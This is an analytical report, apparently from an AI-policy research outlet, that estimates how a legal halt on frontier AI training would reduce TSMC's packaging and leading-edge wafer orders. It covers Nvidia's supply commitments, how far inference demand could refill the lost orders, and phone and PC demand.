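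That attitude makes sense only during a shortage. If a halt left its lines idle, TSMC would want that packaging work back, but it might not get it quickly. The bridges affect how engineers lay out the dies and the substrate, so a customer that had designed a chip for EMIB-T would have to redo part of the design to switch to CoWoS. The longer the shortage lasts, the more customers will have designed for EMIB-T before any halt begins.

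If a halt came with chip limits, TSMC would have far fewer ways to use the freed CoWoS capacity. Governments could stop it from packaging accelerators for inference, and the packages it won back from Amkor or Intel would often contain restricted chips too. That would leave mainly server processors and switches.

### How many wafers a broad halt would idle

Suppose TSMC can package 130,000 wafers a month and accelerators use 90% of this capacity. Frontier research used roughly 22% of AI computing at the end of 2026, assuming developers devoted half of their capacity to it. If accelerator orders fell by the same proportion, a broad halt would remove 0.90 × 0.22, or 19.8%, of all CoWoS demand. If demand equaled capacity before the halt, capacity for about 25,700 wafers a month would become idle.

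But demand was higher than capacity. The investors in TrendForce's June report put the gap at about 20% and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. Some of the customers waiting for packages would take the freed capacity, although the halt would shrink their orders too:

idle wafers = capacity − demand before the halt × (1 − share of demand lost)

| Demand before the halt | Wafers wanted per month | Wanted after the halt | Idle capacity |
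|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to capacity | 130,000 | 104,300 | 25,700 |
| 10% above capacity | 143,000 | 114,700 | 15,300 |
| 20% above capacity | 156,000 | 125,100 | 4,900 |
| 25% above capacity | 162,500 | 130,300 | None |

The gap may have closed more slowly than the investors expected. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply, and talk of higher prices came a month later. That would put idle capacity between 5,000 and 15,000 wafers a month. But customers tend to order more than they need during a shortage, so some of the apparent demand could disappear once capacity became easy to get.

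The research share affects idle capacity about as much as the gap between demand and capacity does. With demand 10% above capacity, a halt would leave about 10,000 wafers idle if the research share were 18%, and about 20,000 if it were 26%. A narrow halt, which would stop only 2% to 5% of computing, would leave none idle.

At Epoch AI's price of $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer, 15,300 idle wafers a month would cost TSMC about $3.1 billion a year in packaging revenue, or 1.8% of its 2026 sales. If no customers were waiting for that capacity, the loss would be $5.2 billion, or 3%. TSMC would separately lose revenue from the processor wafers that would have gone into those packages.

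These calculations assume that new orders fall by the same percentage as computing, which is the least certain step. They also assume that capacity stays at its 2026 level, although TSMC plans to add capacity for about 70,000 wafers a month during 2027. Monthly capacity would therefore grow by nearly 6,000 wafers each month, so delaying the expansion by about three months would avoid a surplus of 15,300 wafers. TSMC can also move some spending between packaging and wafer production, as Wei explained in July. It would then have fewer idle machines to pay for but would still lose the sales the new lines would have brought in.

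## How halted training becomes fewer chip orders, and how fast

New orders would probably fall by a larger percentage than AI computing would. If a broad halt stopped 19% of AI computing, buyers would need 29% to 38% fewer accelerators over the next year than they had planned, before counting any new demand. Orders could fall much further if investors stopped expecting better models. The drop would have little effect on TSMC for the first three months or so, while it finished the wafers already in its factories.

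A halt would reduce orders in three ways:

- Developers would not buy the chips they had planned to use for training.
- Chips already used for training would move to inference, so their owners would buy fewer new chips for inference.
- Cloud companies and investors would expect less from AI and would cut spending even on work that remained legal.

We can estimate the first two effects from how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing. The third depends on what investors believe and could be larger than the other two combined.

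### Chips that training releases

Suppose the world has installed computing capacity S and buyers plan to add A during the next year. Let s be the share of year-end capacity that would have gone to the halted work.

1. Without a halt, capacity at the end of the year would be S + A.
2. The halted work would have used s(S + A) of this, so the permitted work needs (1 − s)(S + A).
3. Buyers already have S, so they need to buy only (1 − s)(S + A) − S, which equals A − s(S + A).
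4. Orders therefore fall by s(S + A). Dividing by the planned orders A gives:

fraction of planned orders lost = s(1 + S/A)

If a halt affected only new purchases, the loss would be s. Chips released from training add a further loss of s × S/A because they replace new purchases. If the stock was due to triple, A is twice S, and a 19% share removes 19% × 1.5, or about 29% of orders. If the stock was due to double, A equals S, and the loss is 38%. Slower growth makes the percentage loss larger because there are fewer planned orders, so the released chips replace a larger share of them.

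The world's stock is growing at a rate between these two cases. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that spending growth would support a two- to threefold increase in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

| Share of computing halted | Orders lost if the stock was due to triple | If it was due to grow 2.5-fold | If it was due to double |
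|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (narrow halt, low) | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 4% (narrow halt, high) | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 19% (broad halt, 2025 share) | 29% | 32% | 38% |
| 22% (broad halt, 2026 share) | 33% | 37% | 44% |

With a 22% share, 2.5-fold growth and demand 10% above capacity, this raises the estimate of idle CoWoS capacity in the first year from about 15,000 to about 34,000 wafers a month.

The released chips reduce orders only once. After buyers have put them to use, the permitted work needs 1 − s of the chips planned for each later year, so the loss falls back to 19%. The chips released by a broad halt would equal about five weeks of planned purchases if the stock was due to triple, or about ten weeks if it was due to double.

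### When the formula would be wrong

The calculation assumes that a chip released from training is as useful for inference as a new one. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress described the company's computing platform as "fungible for every model and workload", meaning that owners can switch it freely between uses. She had a reason to stress this, since Nvidia has been helping AI developers pay for its chips and wanted to show that it could redeploy them if a developer failed. The same flexibility would reduce TSMC's orders after a halt, because a redeployed chip replaces one that TSMC would have made.

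Older chips released from training may have too little memory to run the largest models efficiently. If each released chip did half the useful work the formula assumes, a broad halt would remove 24% of orders if the stock of chips had been due to triple, or 29% if it had been due to double. If inspectors sealed training clusters instead of letting them run other work, the loss would be only 19%. The loss would also be smaller if owners scrapped old chips during the year.

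The chips must also reach companies that need them. SpaceXAI's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that an owner can rent out an entire site, but a company with a long lease or an unusual chip design might find that harder. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software from Nvidia's GPUs, so a customer can't always move its work to whichever chips are free.

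The formula also assumes that everyone else's demand grows as planned. Inference customers might instead buy more because chips have become easier to get, which would replace some of the lost orders, or buy less because the halt has made them pessimistic, which would add to the loss.

Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so its sales figures can't be used to test the value of s. Developers may buy new chips mainly for training and later move them to inference. If so, a halt would affect new orders more than the training shares for chips already running imply.

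### Lower expectations

Companies buy accelerators mostly to meet growing demand, so a modest fall in the growth they expect can cut their orders sharply, even if they keep using every chip they own.

Let g be the factor by which the whole stock was due to grow, and h the factor by which buyers now expect the permitted work to grow. The loss is then:

fraction of planned orders lost = 1 − ((1 − s) × h − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

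When h equals g, this gives the same answer as the earlier formula. The table below assumes that the stock was due to triple.

| Expected growth in permitted work | Orders lost in a broad halt (19%) | Orders lost in a narrow halt (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as planned | 29% | 5% |
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 29% |
| Twofold | 69% | 53% |

The loss from a broad halt would double if buyers expected the permitted work to grow 2.3-fold instead of threefold. TSMC would lose as many orders from a narrow halt that reduced expected growth to 2.5-fold as from a broad halt that left expectations unchanged. The legal scope of a halt could therefore matter less than how it changed buyers' expectations for AI.

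Confidence probably matters, because the frontier developers depend on outside financing. Kress said in August that they were growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and was working with six large investment firms on financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion. It expected about a quarter of its business in the following year to come from developers that needed its financial support.

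As a rough calculation, if Nvidia accounts for 27% of TSMC's revenue, the orders behind that quarter of Nvidia's business make up nearly 7%. About half of that computing would be for research, which the first two effects already cover. If the developers also lost the financing for the other half, TSMC would lose a further 3% of its revenue, or about $6 billion at the 2026 level.

AI companies could also lose venture capital. Kress said that they had raised more than $400 billion of it in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that they spend about 70% of it on computing. CFO Dive cites a Crunchbase report that about a third of all global venture funding in the second quarter went to Anthropic. Many of these investors presumably expect future profits to come from better models.

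The hyperscalers have more money of their own, but it is limited. Kress cited expectations that the five largest would spend nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI, this spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction, and it is not guaranteed to keep growing quickly after 2026. If the hyperscalers have to borrow to expand further, lenders' expectations will matter more.

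However, a halt might make some AI companies safer to lend to. A developer that was no longer allowed to do research could use its research chips to serve customers and might become profitable much sooner. It would also have less reason to fear losing those customers to a rival's next model. But companies behind the frontier could catch up and push prices down. Lenders who only want regular repayments might still stay, though shareholders who had hoped for enormous growth might leave.

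Current use of computing also supports spending. Kress said customers were using all the Nvidia computing in every cloud, and the cloud industry had signed more than $2 trillion of business it had yet to deliver. But the $2 trillion presumably includes very large contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on investors to help pay for their computing.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 offers a limited test of a halt's effects. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters described investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). A halt would raise some of the same worries.

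Twelve days after its industry's share prices fell, Nvidia predicted revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which covers most of 2027, from about 70% to about 75%, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports. The forecast quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer notes, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4% from the previous quarter.

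This shows that buyers do not always cut their orders when share prices fall, but it is weaker evidence about a halt. Shortages were still limiting Nvidia's sales, so weaker demand would at first have shortened the queue for its chips without reducing revenue. Investors were also considering only the possibility of a new law. After a real halt, they would know that the next generation of models would not arrive while the law lasted.

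### Chips already on their way

TSMC would probably finish and deliver most of the accelerator wafers it had already started. AMD and Apple can't use a wafer of half-built Nvidia processors, and scrapping it would waste most of its cost. In July, TSMC reported 87 days of inventory, up by a week, mainly because it was increasing N2 production. Epoch AI estimates that going from wafer to finished accelerator takes 10 to 16 weeks, which also suggests that work already under way would support roughly a quarter's revenue.

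Inventory held by customers would have the opposite effect. Nvidia had $32 billion of inventory in July, about four months of its production costs at that quarter's rate, with some of it built up for the Vera Rubin launch. After a halt, Nvidia could ship from this inventory while ordering less from TSMC. Cloud companies could also draw on the millions of H100-equivalents they have bought but not yet switched on.

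A delay alone does not reduce the total loss. If buyers must accept chips during the first three months that they no longer need, they can buy fewer later in the year. The table below shows how much they would have to cut their remaining orders, assuming a 19% share and equal planned orders each month.

| Orders that buyers cannot cut | Cut in the rest of the year if the stock was due to triple | If it was due to double |
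|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 38% |
| First three months | 38% | 51% |
| First six months | 57% | 76% |

Buyers might spread these cuts over more than a year, especially if they expected inference to grow faster later. TSMC's first quarterly results after a halt could look reassuring while its customers planned much larger cuts for the following quarters.

### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia has promised to buy far more from its suppliers than it had promised a year ago. The October 2025 figure comes from company commentary republished by Boardroom Alpha, the next two from the quarterly report Nvidia filed in August (Nvidia, 2026), and the latest total from *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

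| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn |
| April 2026 | $119bn |
| July 2026 | $279bn |
| October 2026 | $390bn |

The $390 billion is more than eight times what Nvidia probably spent at TSMC in 2026, but most of the money seems to be for other suppliers. Nvidia describes the July commitments as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". The Korean news article *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that they came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Nvidia does not publish TSMC's share.

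The memory contracts could still help TSMC indirectly. Nvidia needs processors to make use of high-bandwidth memory, so if it had to pay for the memory anyway, it would have a reason to keep ordering wafers and sell the finished accelerators at a lower price. But while memory was scarce, Nvidia might be able to resell some of the contracts or convert them to other products, which would weaken this effect.

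The commitments also cover only part of Nvidia's planned production. Of the $279 billion committed as of July, Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. Its current forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At the gross margin of 72% to 73% that Kress expected, producing those goods would cost about $200 billion, so the $87 billion due that year covered less than half of the cost. The increase in commitments since July has probably raised that fraction.

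Some of these promises are also flexible. Nvidia has agreements that let suppliers buy materials according to criteria it sets. It says it can in certain instances cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it extra. An order therefore becomes harder to cancel or change as it moves from a forecast to a supply agreement and then to a firm purchase order. Outsiders don't know how much of TSMC's business is at each stage.

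In April 2025 the United States suddenly required an export licence for the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. It took a similar but smaller charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, when demand for its H200 chips in China weakened. Both times Nvidia bore the cost of goods its suppliers had made or were due to provide. But it could easily afford those charges while its other sales were growing, and it had good reason to protect its relationship with TSMC. A halt that hurt its whole data-centre business would give it much more reason to renegotiate.

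### Prepayments and cancellation terms

Chip customers sometimes prepay a foundry to reserve capacity. A prepayment discourages cancellation because the customer may lose the money, but it does not guarantee revenue for TSMC, which records it as a liability until it delivers the wafers. If the contract lets the customer apply the prepayment to a different chip or a later delivery, TSMC keeps the cash for the time being but records less revenue that year.

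There are no public figures for how much AI customers have prepaid TSMC or what they would owe for cancelling, so it is impossible to say how many months of orders the contracts protect. TSMC also might not enforce every penalty. Asked about prices in July, Wei said that TSMC was a partner and did not want to squeeze its customers out of the market. For the same reason, TSMC could let a customer delay an order in return for a promise of future business.

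The wording of the law could also affect whether customers can get out of their contracts. A ban on training alone would not make it illegal to buy or deliver an accelerator, so a customer would probably struggle to argue that the ban excused it from paying. If the halt also limited chips, governments could forbid delivery, and customers would have a much better case for cancelling.

Agreements further along the supply chain also give chip orders some protection. Nvidia has promised selected AI clouds $36 billion, typically over six years, to rent computing capacity that they might not be able to rent to others. This helps them borrow to buy Nvidia's chips. In a halt, Nvidia would bear part of the cost of their empty data centres, so they would have less reason to cancel orders immediately.

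Commitments to distant projects are weaker. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio. But each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease starts, and Nvidia expects the first of nine phases in fiscal 2029. A halt in 2027 could stop later phases before Nvidia or OpenAI had ordered the chips. At Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion of potential revenue per gigawatt, equipping the whole 4.25-gigawatt site once would bring Nvidia up to $170 billion. TSMC's usual 10% share of that revenue would be about $17 billion.

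TSMC has no similar exposure to the developers' debts or rent. When asked in July whether TSMC would invest in or finance its customers' customers, Wei said it did not make such arrangements. TSMC could still lose the orders that such financing supports.

### Revenue postponed and revenue lost

Some orders would come back after a temporary halt. Suppose the stock was due to triple and a broad halt lasted exactly one year. Buyers would have skipped purchases equal to 57% of the original stock. If their training plans had not changed, they would then have to buy that same amount on top of their normal orders to avoid taking chips from inference, so all of the missing demand for computing would return.

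TSMC might not be able to meet this demand quickly. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. If TSMC's factories were already full when the halt ended, it could catch up only as it added capacity, and it could not recover the production time lost during the halt. TSMC could instead make chips during the halt and store them, but someone would have to pay for them and accept that newer products might soon make them less valuable.

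The returning orders would also be worth less. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If that continued, the postponed computing would cost about a third less a year later. TSMC's revenue from these orders might fall by less than that, because it charges more for newer wafers and more complex packaging, but it probably wouldn't recover the full amount.

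If a customer postponed an order from 2027 to 2028 instead of cancelling it, TSMC would still lose revenue in 2027 but would lose much less over the two years. The expected length of the halt affects both the size of the loss and how much of it TSMC can recover. In a pause of a few months, cloud companies might accept deliveries on schedule, use the chips for inference and keep their place in the queue. If they expected the halt to last for decades, they would cancel whatever their contracts allowed and let the remaining orders run out.

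## How far inference could refill the lost orders

Inference would probably replace about 60% of the accelerator orders TSMC would lose in the first year of a broad halt, though anything from 20% to 100% is plausible. The figure depends on how much demand TSMC was failing to meet before the halt and whether customers' AI use would keep growing once the models stopped improving.

### The queue for leading-edge chips

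On TSMC's July 2026 call, a Deutsche Bank analyst assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes exceeded the company's supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the real gap was much larger. C.C. Wei called it "a very big gap" but gave no number, and TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied the analyst's range.

We can estimate how much of N3 would stay busy after a halt:

demand after the halt ÷ capacity = D × (1 − a × f)

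*D* is demand before the halt as a multiple of capacity, *a* is AI's share of that demand, and *f* is the fraction of AI orders lost. The table sets *f* at 37%, which is the loss from a broad halt if research uses 22% of computing and the stock of chips was due to grow 2.5-fold. For *a*, the table uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of AI's share of N3 output, which are just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

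| Demand before the halt | N3 demand after it, 2026 mix | N3 demand after it, 2027 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above capacity | 86% of capacity | 75% |
| 30% above capacity | 101% | 89% |
| 50% above capacity | 117% | 102% |

With the 2026 mix, a 30% gap would keep the N3 lines full without new demand, but it would not be enough in 2027 because AI would account for more of both the queue and the output. The queue may also be shorter than it looks, since Wei doubts that customers' forecasts can simply be added up.

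TSMC is also adding capacity to meet more of the demand it can't yet serve. A Goldman Sachs analyst on the call recalled a company chart that showed N2-family capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the figure was now bigger. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was "not very sure" whether it would dip before then. As capacity grows, TSMC might have fewer unserved buyers to replace the lost orders if a halt came later.

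### Rents and revenue

GPU rental prices also point to a shortage. They rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures differ too much to give a precise price. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents were still rising in late November, four years after the chip's release, so customers were evidently short of older chips as well as new ones.

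Revenue at the leading developers grew even faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for coding and other agents. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year.

Revenue is a poor guide to chip orders, however. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. If its gross margin rose from 40% to the 85% that Palazzolo reports, the cost of serving its customers rose only about 3.3-fold. Much of the extra revenue would then have been gross profit, which adds to chip orders only if Anthropic spends it on more computing.

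### What the growth in inference capacity measures

In November 2026, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs inference, so the figure measures how much agent work the chips could do, whether or not they are used for it. It is therefore weak evidence that developers have moved computing from research to inference.

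The two rates differ because arithmetic speed is only part of what inference needs. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and stored data about the conversation so far from memory. Agents have long conversations because every file they open and every result they receive becomes part of the input to the next step. SemiAnalysis notes that these long contexts strain high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some of the stored data to slower memory. The index described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

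Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an idea of how much context length matters. It estimates how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all served Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Possible output per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
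| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million |

A long agent session uses about 40 times as much capacity per token of output as an ordinary request. If customers moved from chatting to running agents, they could use many of the chips freed from training, even if the number of users did not grow.

The 4.6-fold figure is partly bad news for TSMC. Dividing it by 2.6 shows that each unit of computing could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier, so usage has to grow by that much before it requires any additional computing.

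Actual usage grew much faster than that. Google's token volume has been rising about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. But a token from a tiny model behind a search page counts the same as one from the largest model, and the chips in the table could have handled all of the world's tokens at short or medium lengths. The shortage seems to be in capacity for large models in long sessions, which is also where revenue has grown.

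### Server processors and network chips

Agents add to demand for CPUs as well as accelerators. According to Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, they use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. In July Wei said that CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators used the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers among them. A cancelled accelerator order could therefore free wafers for a server processor that TSMC was already rationing. AMD would be one of the main buyers. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, describes it as a winner from agents even though it may not be taking any of Nvidia's share in AI systems.

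Other HPC chips could replace a useful part of the loss but probably not all of it. If accelerators bring TSMC $44 billion a year, a 37% cut would cost it about $16 billion. Other HPC chips bring in about $72 billion, so their sales would have to be 23% higher than planned to make up the difference.

When an owner moves a GPU from training to inference, TSMC loses the sale of a new accelerator, but CPU sales may rise because the agents running on the old GPU could need more CPUs than the training did. However, a broad halt would end the CPU demand from reinforcement learning.

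Inference looks less likely to refill the lost orders for network chips. A training run can use tens of thousands of accelerators, which need many switches between racks. In Epoch AI's calculation, a single rack of 72 GPUs serves a trillion-parameter model. More inference would still need switches, but probably fewer for each accelerator.

### From the queue to new uses

Refill would happen in stages:

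1. TSMC offers the freed wafers to buyers who are already waiting, at current prices. A cancelled accelerator also frees its packaging and its high-bandwidth memory, so another accelerator buyer can take over the whole set.
2. Developers put their former training chips to work for customers they had been holding back. Anthropic, for example, had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.
3. Once those customers have what they want, rents fall, and uses that were too expensive become worthwhile.
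4. Cloud companies compare the lower rents with the price of new accelerators. If the rent no longer covers the cost, they stop ordering, even if every chip they own is busy.

The last stage matters most to TSMC, because full data centres do not guarantee new orders. How far rents would fall depends on how strongly customers respond to price. If a broad halt freed 22% of computing, the permitted uses would have to expand by 28% to absorb it. If the elasticity of demand (the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price) were 1, rents would have to fall by 22%, which would only cancel the rise of early 2026. If it were 0.5, they would have to fall by 39%, and many planned purchases would no longer be worthwhile.

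Providers could also use cheaper chips to give faster answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites test results in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, handling 1,536 requests at once, produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 per user. With five requests, it produced only 804 a second, or 161 per user. Answering five times as fast therefore took about 60 times as much machine time per token. Few customers would pay for that much speed today, but the figures show that even a modest improvement in speed could use much more computing.

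### Does growth depend on new models?

The main objection is that customers may be buying more AI because it keeps getting better. Agents became useful for long coding tasks only after models improved, and each improvement made new kinds of work possible. If a halt froze the models, users might soon run out of new uses for them.

Customers seem willing to pay for the newest abilities. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, which performed about as well as the GPT-5 of the previous August. Users still seem to have received GPT-5.5 well, though Epoch AI had little recent revenue data for OpenAI. But Epoch AI thinks demand for open-weight models may be surging, so there are buyers for abilities that are most of a year old if the price is low enough. This is only indirect evidence of demand for frozen models, because Kimi K2.6 was a new product.

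Some of today's inference supports AI research and would also disappear with it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. A broad halt would make much of that work illegal or pointless.

However, many people still make little use of existing models. Only about 47% of software developers used AI every day in mid-2025, according to a survey that Epoch AI cites. If those daily users had all relied on it as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to, or as Meta's staff do, they would have needed between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is more than the Blackwell chips of the time could have supplied for long sessions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has since more than doubled. Companies also need time to reorganise work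 around a new tool, so usage could keep growing after the models stopped changing. This growth would be strongest in the first year or two and would then run out, which makes it much more doubtful that inference could refill the lost orders in a halt that lasts for decades.

Past price cuts are weak evidence on whether lower prices would bring in new demand. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch, but it was also a better model, so we can't separate the two effects. Over the past year, usage grew sharply even though GPU rents rose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that the price of a finished task did not fall either, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, used more tokens as each token got cheaper. Better models and wider adoption must therefore explain most of the recent growth. An elasticity of 1 is possible,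 but the 2026 boom is not evidence for it.

### Less computing for each answer

Even if usage kept growing, developers might need less computing to serve it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Zhu finds a slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices falling by about half each year. That estimate changes a great deal when Zhu leaves out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, so the true rate is very uncertain.

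Savings from better serving software directly replace new orders for TSMC because the software runs on chips that customers already own, whereas savings from better hardware require customers to buy new chips. Koparkar says that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 system before it. That is a vendor's best case, but a cloud company that can't get more electricity would have a strong reason to replace its chips even if total demand didn't grow.

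A third kind of saving comes from small new models that match larger old ones. Developers have to train these models, so a broad halt would slow these savings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would require approval for most of the training runs involved. But the halt would also hold back new models that use more tokens per task, which have so far used up the savings. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

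Frozen models could also lose their price premium, as rivals outside an American pause caught up or customers settled for cheaper alternatives. That would hurt developers more than TSMC. A developer with an 85% gross margin could halve its prices and still have a margin of 70%. If usage doubled in response, revenue would stay the same and the developer would need twice as much computing. The danger for TSMC is that a developer with lower profits and no better model on the way might be unable to raise the money for that computing.

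### How fast inference would have to grow

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing. The five frontier developers use 22 for research and 22 for inference, and everyone else uses 56. The stock was due to grow 2.5-fold in the next year.

1. Without a halt, the world would have 250 units after a year, so buyers would order 150.
2. A broad halt removes the 55 units that research would have used. If everything else grows as planned, the world needs 195 units and buyers order 95, which is 37% fewer.
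3. To bring orders back to 150, the developers' inference must use 110 units instead of 55. It has to grow fivefold in a year.

| Growth in frontier developers' inference computing | Change in orders from plan | Share of the loss refilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | −37% | 0% |
| 3-fold | −29% | 20% |
| 4-fold | −15% | 60% |
| 5-fold | None | 100% |

Inference would have to grow sixfold if the stock of chips had been expected to triple, and fourfold if it had been expected to double. It would have to grow less if other users, such as smaller developers, took some of the chips.

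Orders could stay level with the previous year much more easily. If the stock also grew 2.5-fold in the previous year, buyers added 60 units then. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves 49% a year, so the same spending would now buy about 89 units. Even with no refill, buyers would order 95 units, which would cost slightly more than the previous year's chips. In this example, TSMC would lose nearly all of a year's growth in AI orders, but its AI sales wouldn't shrink.

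Inference computing has grown fivefold before. OpenAI's total computing roughly quadrupled in 2025 while inference rose from about a quarter of its spending to half, so its inference computing grew about 7.5-fold. But OpenAI was releasing better models all year. If the margin figures are right, Anthropic's serving costs rose 3.3-fold, and inference growth of that size would replace only about a third of the lost orders.

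The evidence from token counts is similarly mixed. If chips again become 77% better at agent work relative to their arithmetic speed, five times as much computing could do nearly nine times as much agent work, so tenfold growth in tokens would be just enough to use it. If better software also halved the computing needed per token, token use would have to grow almost 18-fold.

The 60% estimate assumes fourfold growth. This growth rate is well below OpenAI's in 2025, to allow for models being frozen. It is somewhat above Anthropic's because a shortage had been limiting Anthropic's sales. A narrow halt would remove so few orders that the existing queue would probably replace them all.

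A glut of chips would make the lost orders much harder to refill. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the chips due by the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, they could support annual revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Fivefold growth would bring the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by then. Prices may fall sharply before 2027, which would narrow the gap, but the comparison suggests that the 2026 shortage might not last. A halt that began after the shortage ended would add chips previously used for research to a market that already had too many.

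## How far phones and PCs could refill the leading edge

Phones and PCs would probably replace only 5% to 10% of the AI revenue that TSMC would lose in the first year of a broad halt. A halt would free N3 and N2 wafers for device makers, as well as memory, which has become so expensive that people are buying fewer phones and PCs. But most of the lost sales are of cheap phones, which don't use TSMC's newest nodes. Sales of expensive phones have hardly fallen, so there is little to regain.

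### Fewer phones, more phone revenue

TSMC's smartphone revenue grew to about $28 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, roughly 14% more than in the same months of 2025, even though smartphones' share of its total revenue fell from 29% in 2025 to 21% in the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices explain part of the increase. Zeng reported in March that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5%, and phone makers have begun moving to the more expensive N2 process.

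Meanwhile, phone makers were selling far fewer phones. In its December forecast, IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%. IDC mainly blames AI data centres, whose supply agreements and orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage). By August, memory cost more than four times as much as a year earlier (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

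IDC's figures imply that the whole decline in phones is at the cheap end:

| Shipments | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −353 million |
| Phones at $200 or more | 734 million | 773 million | +39 million |
| All phones | 1,267 million | 953 million | −314 million |
| PCs | 296 million | 227 million | −69 million |

Some phones move into the upper group only because their prices have risen, so demand for better phones has not necessarily grown. But iPhone sales have also held up. Popal and colleagues expected them to fall by 1.3% in 2026, and IDC now expects a 2.8% fall in 2027. Regional forecasts show the same pattern. In May, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800.

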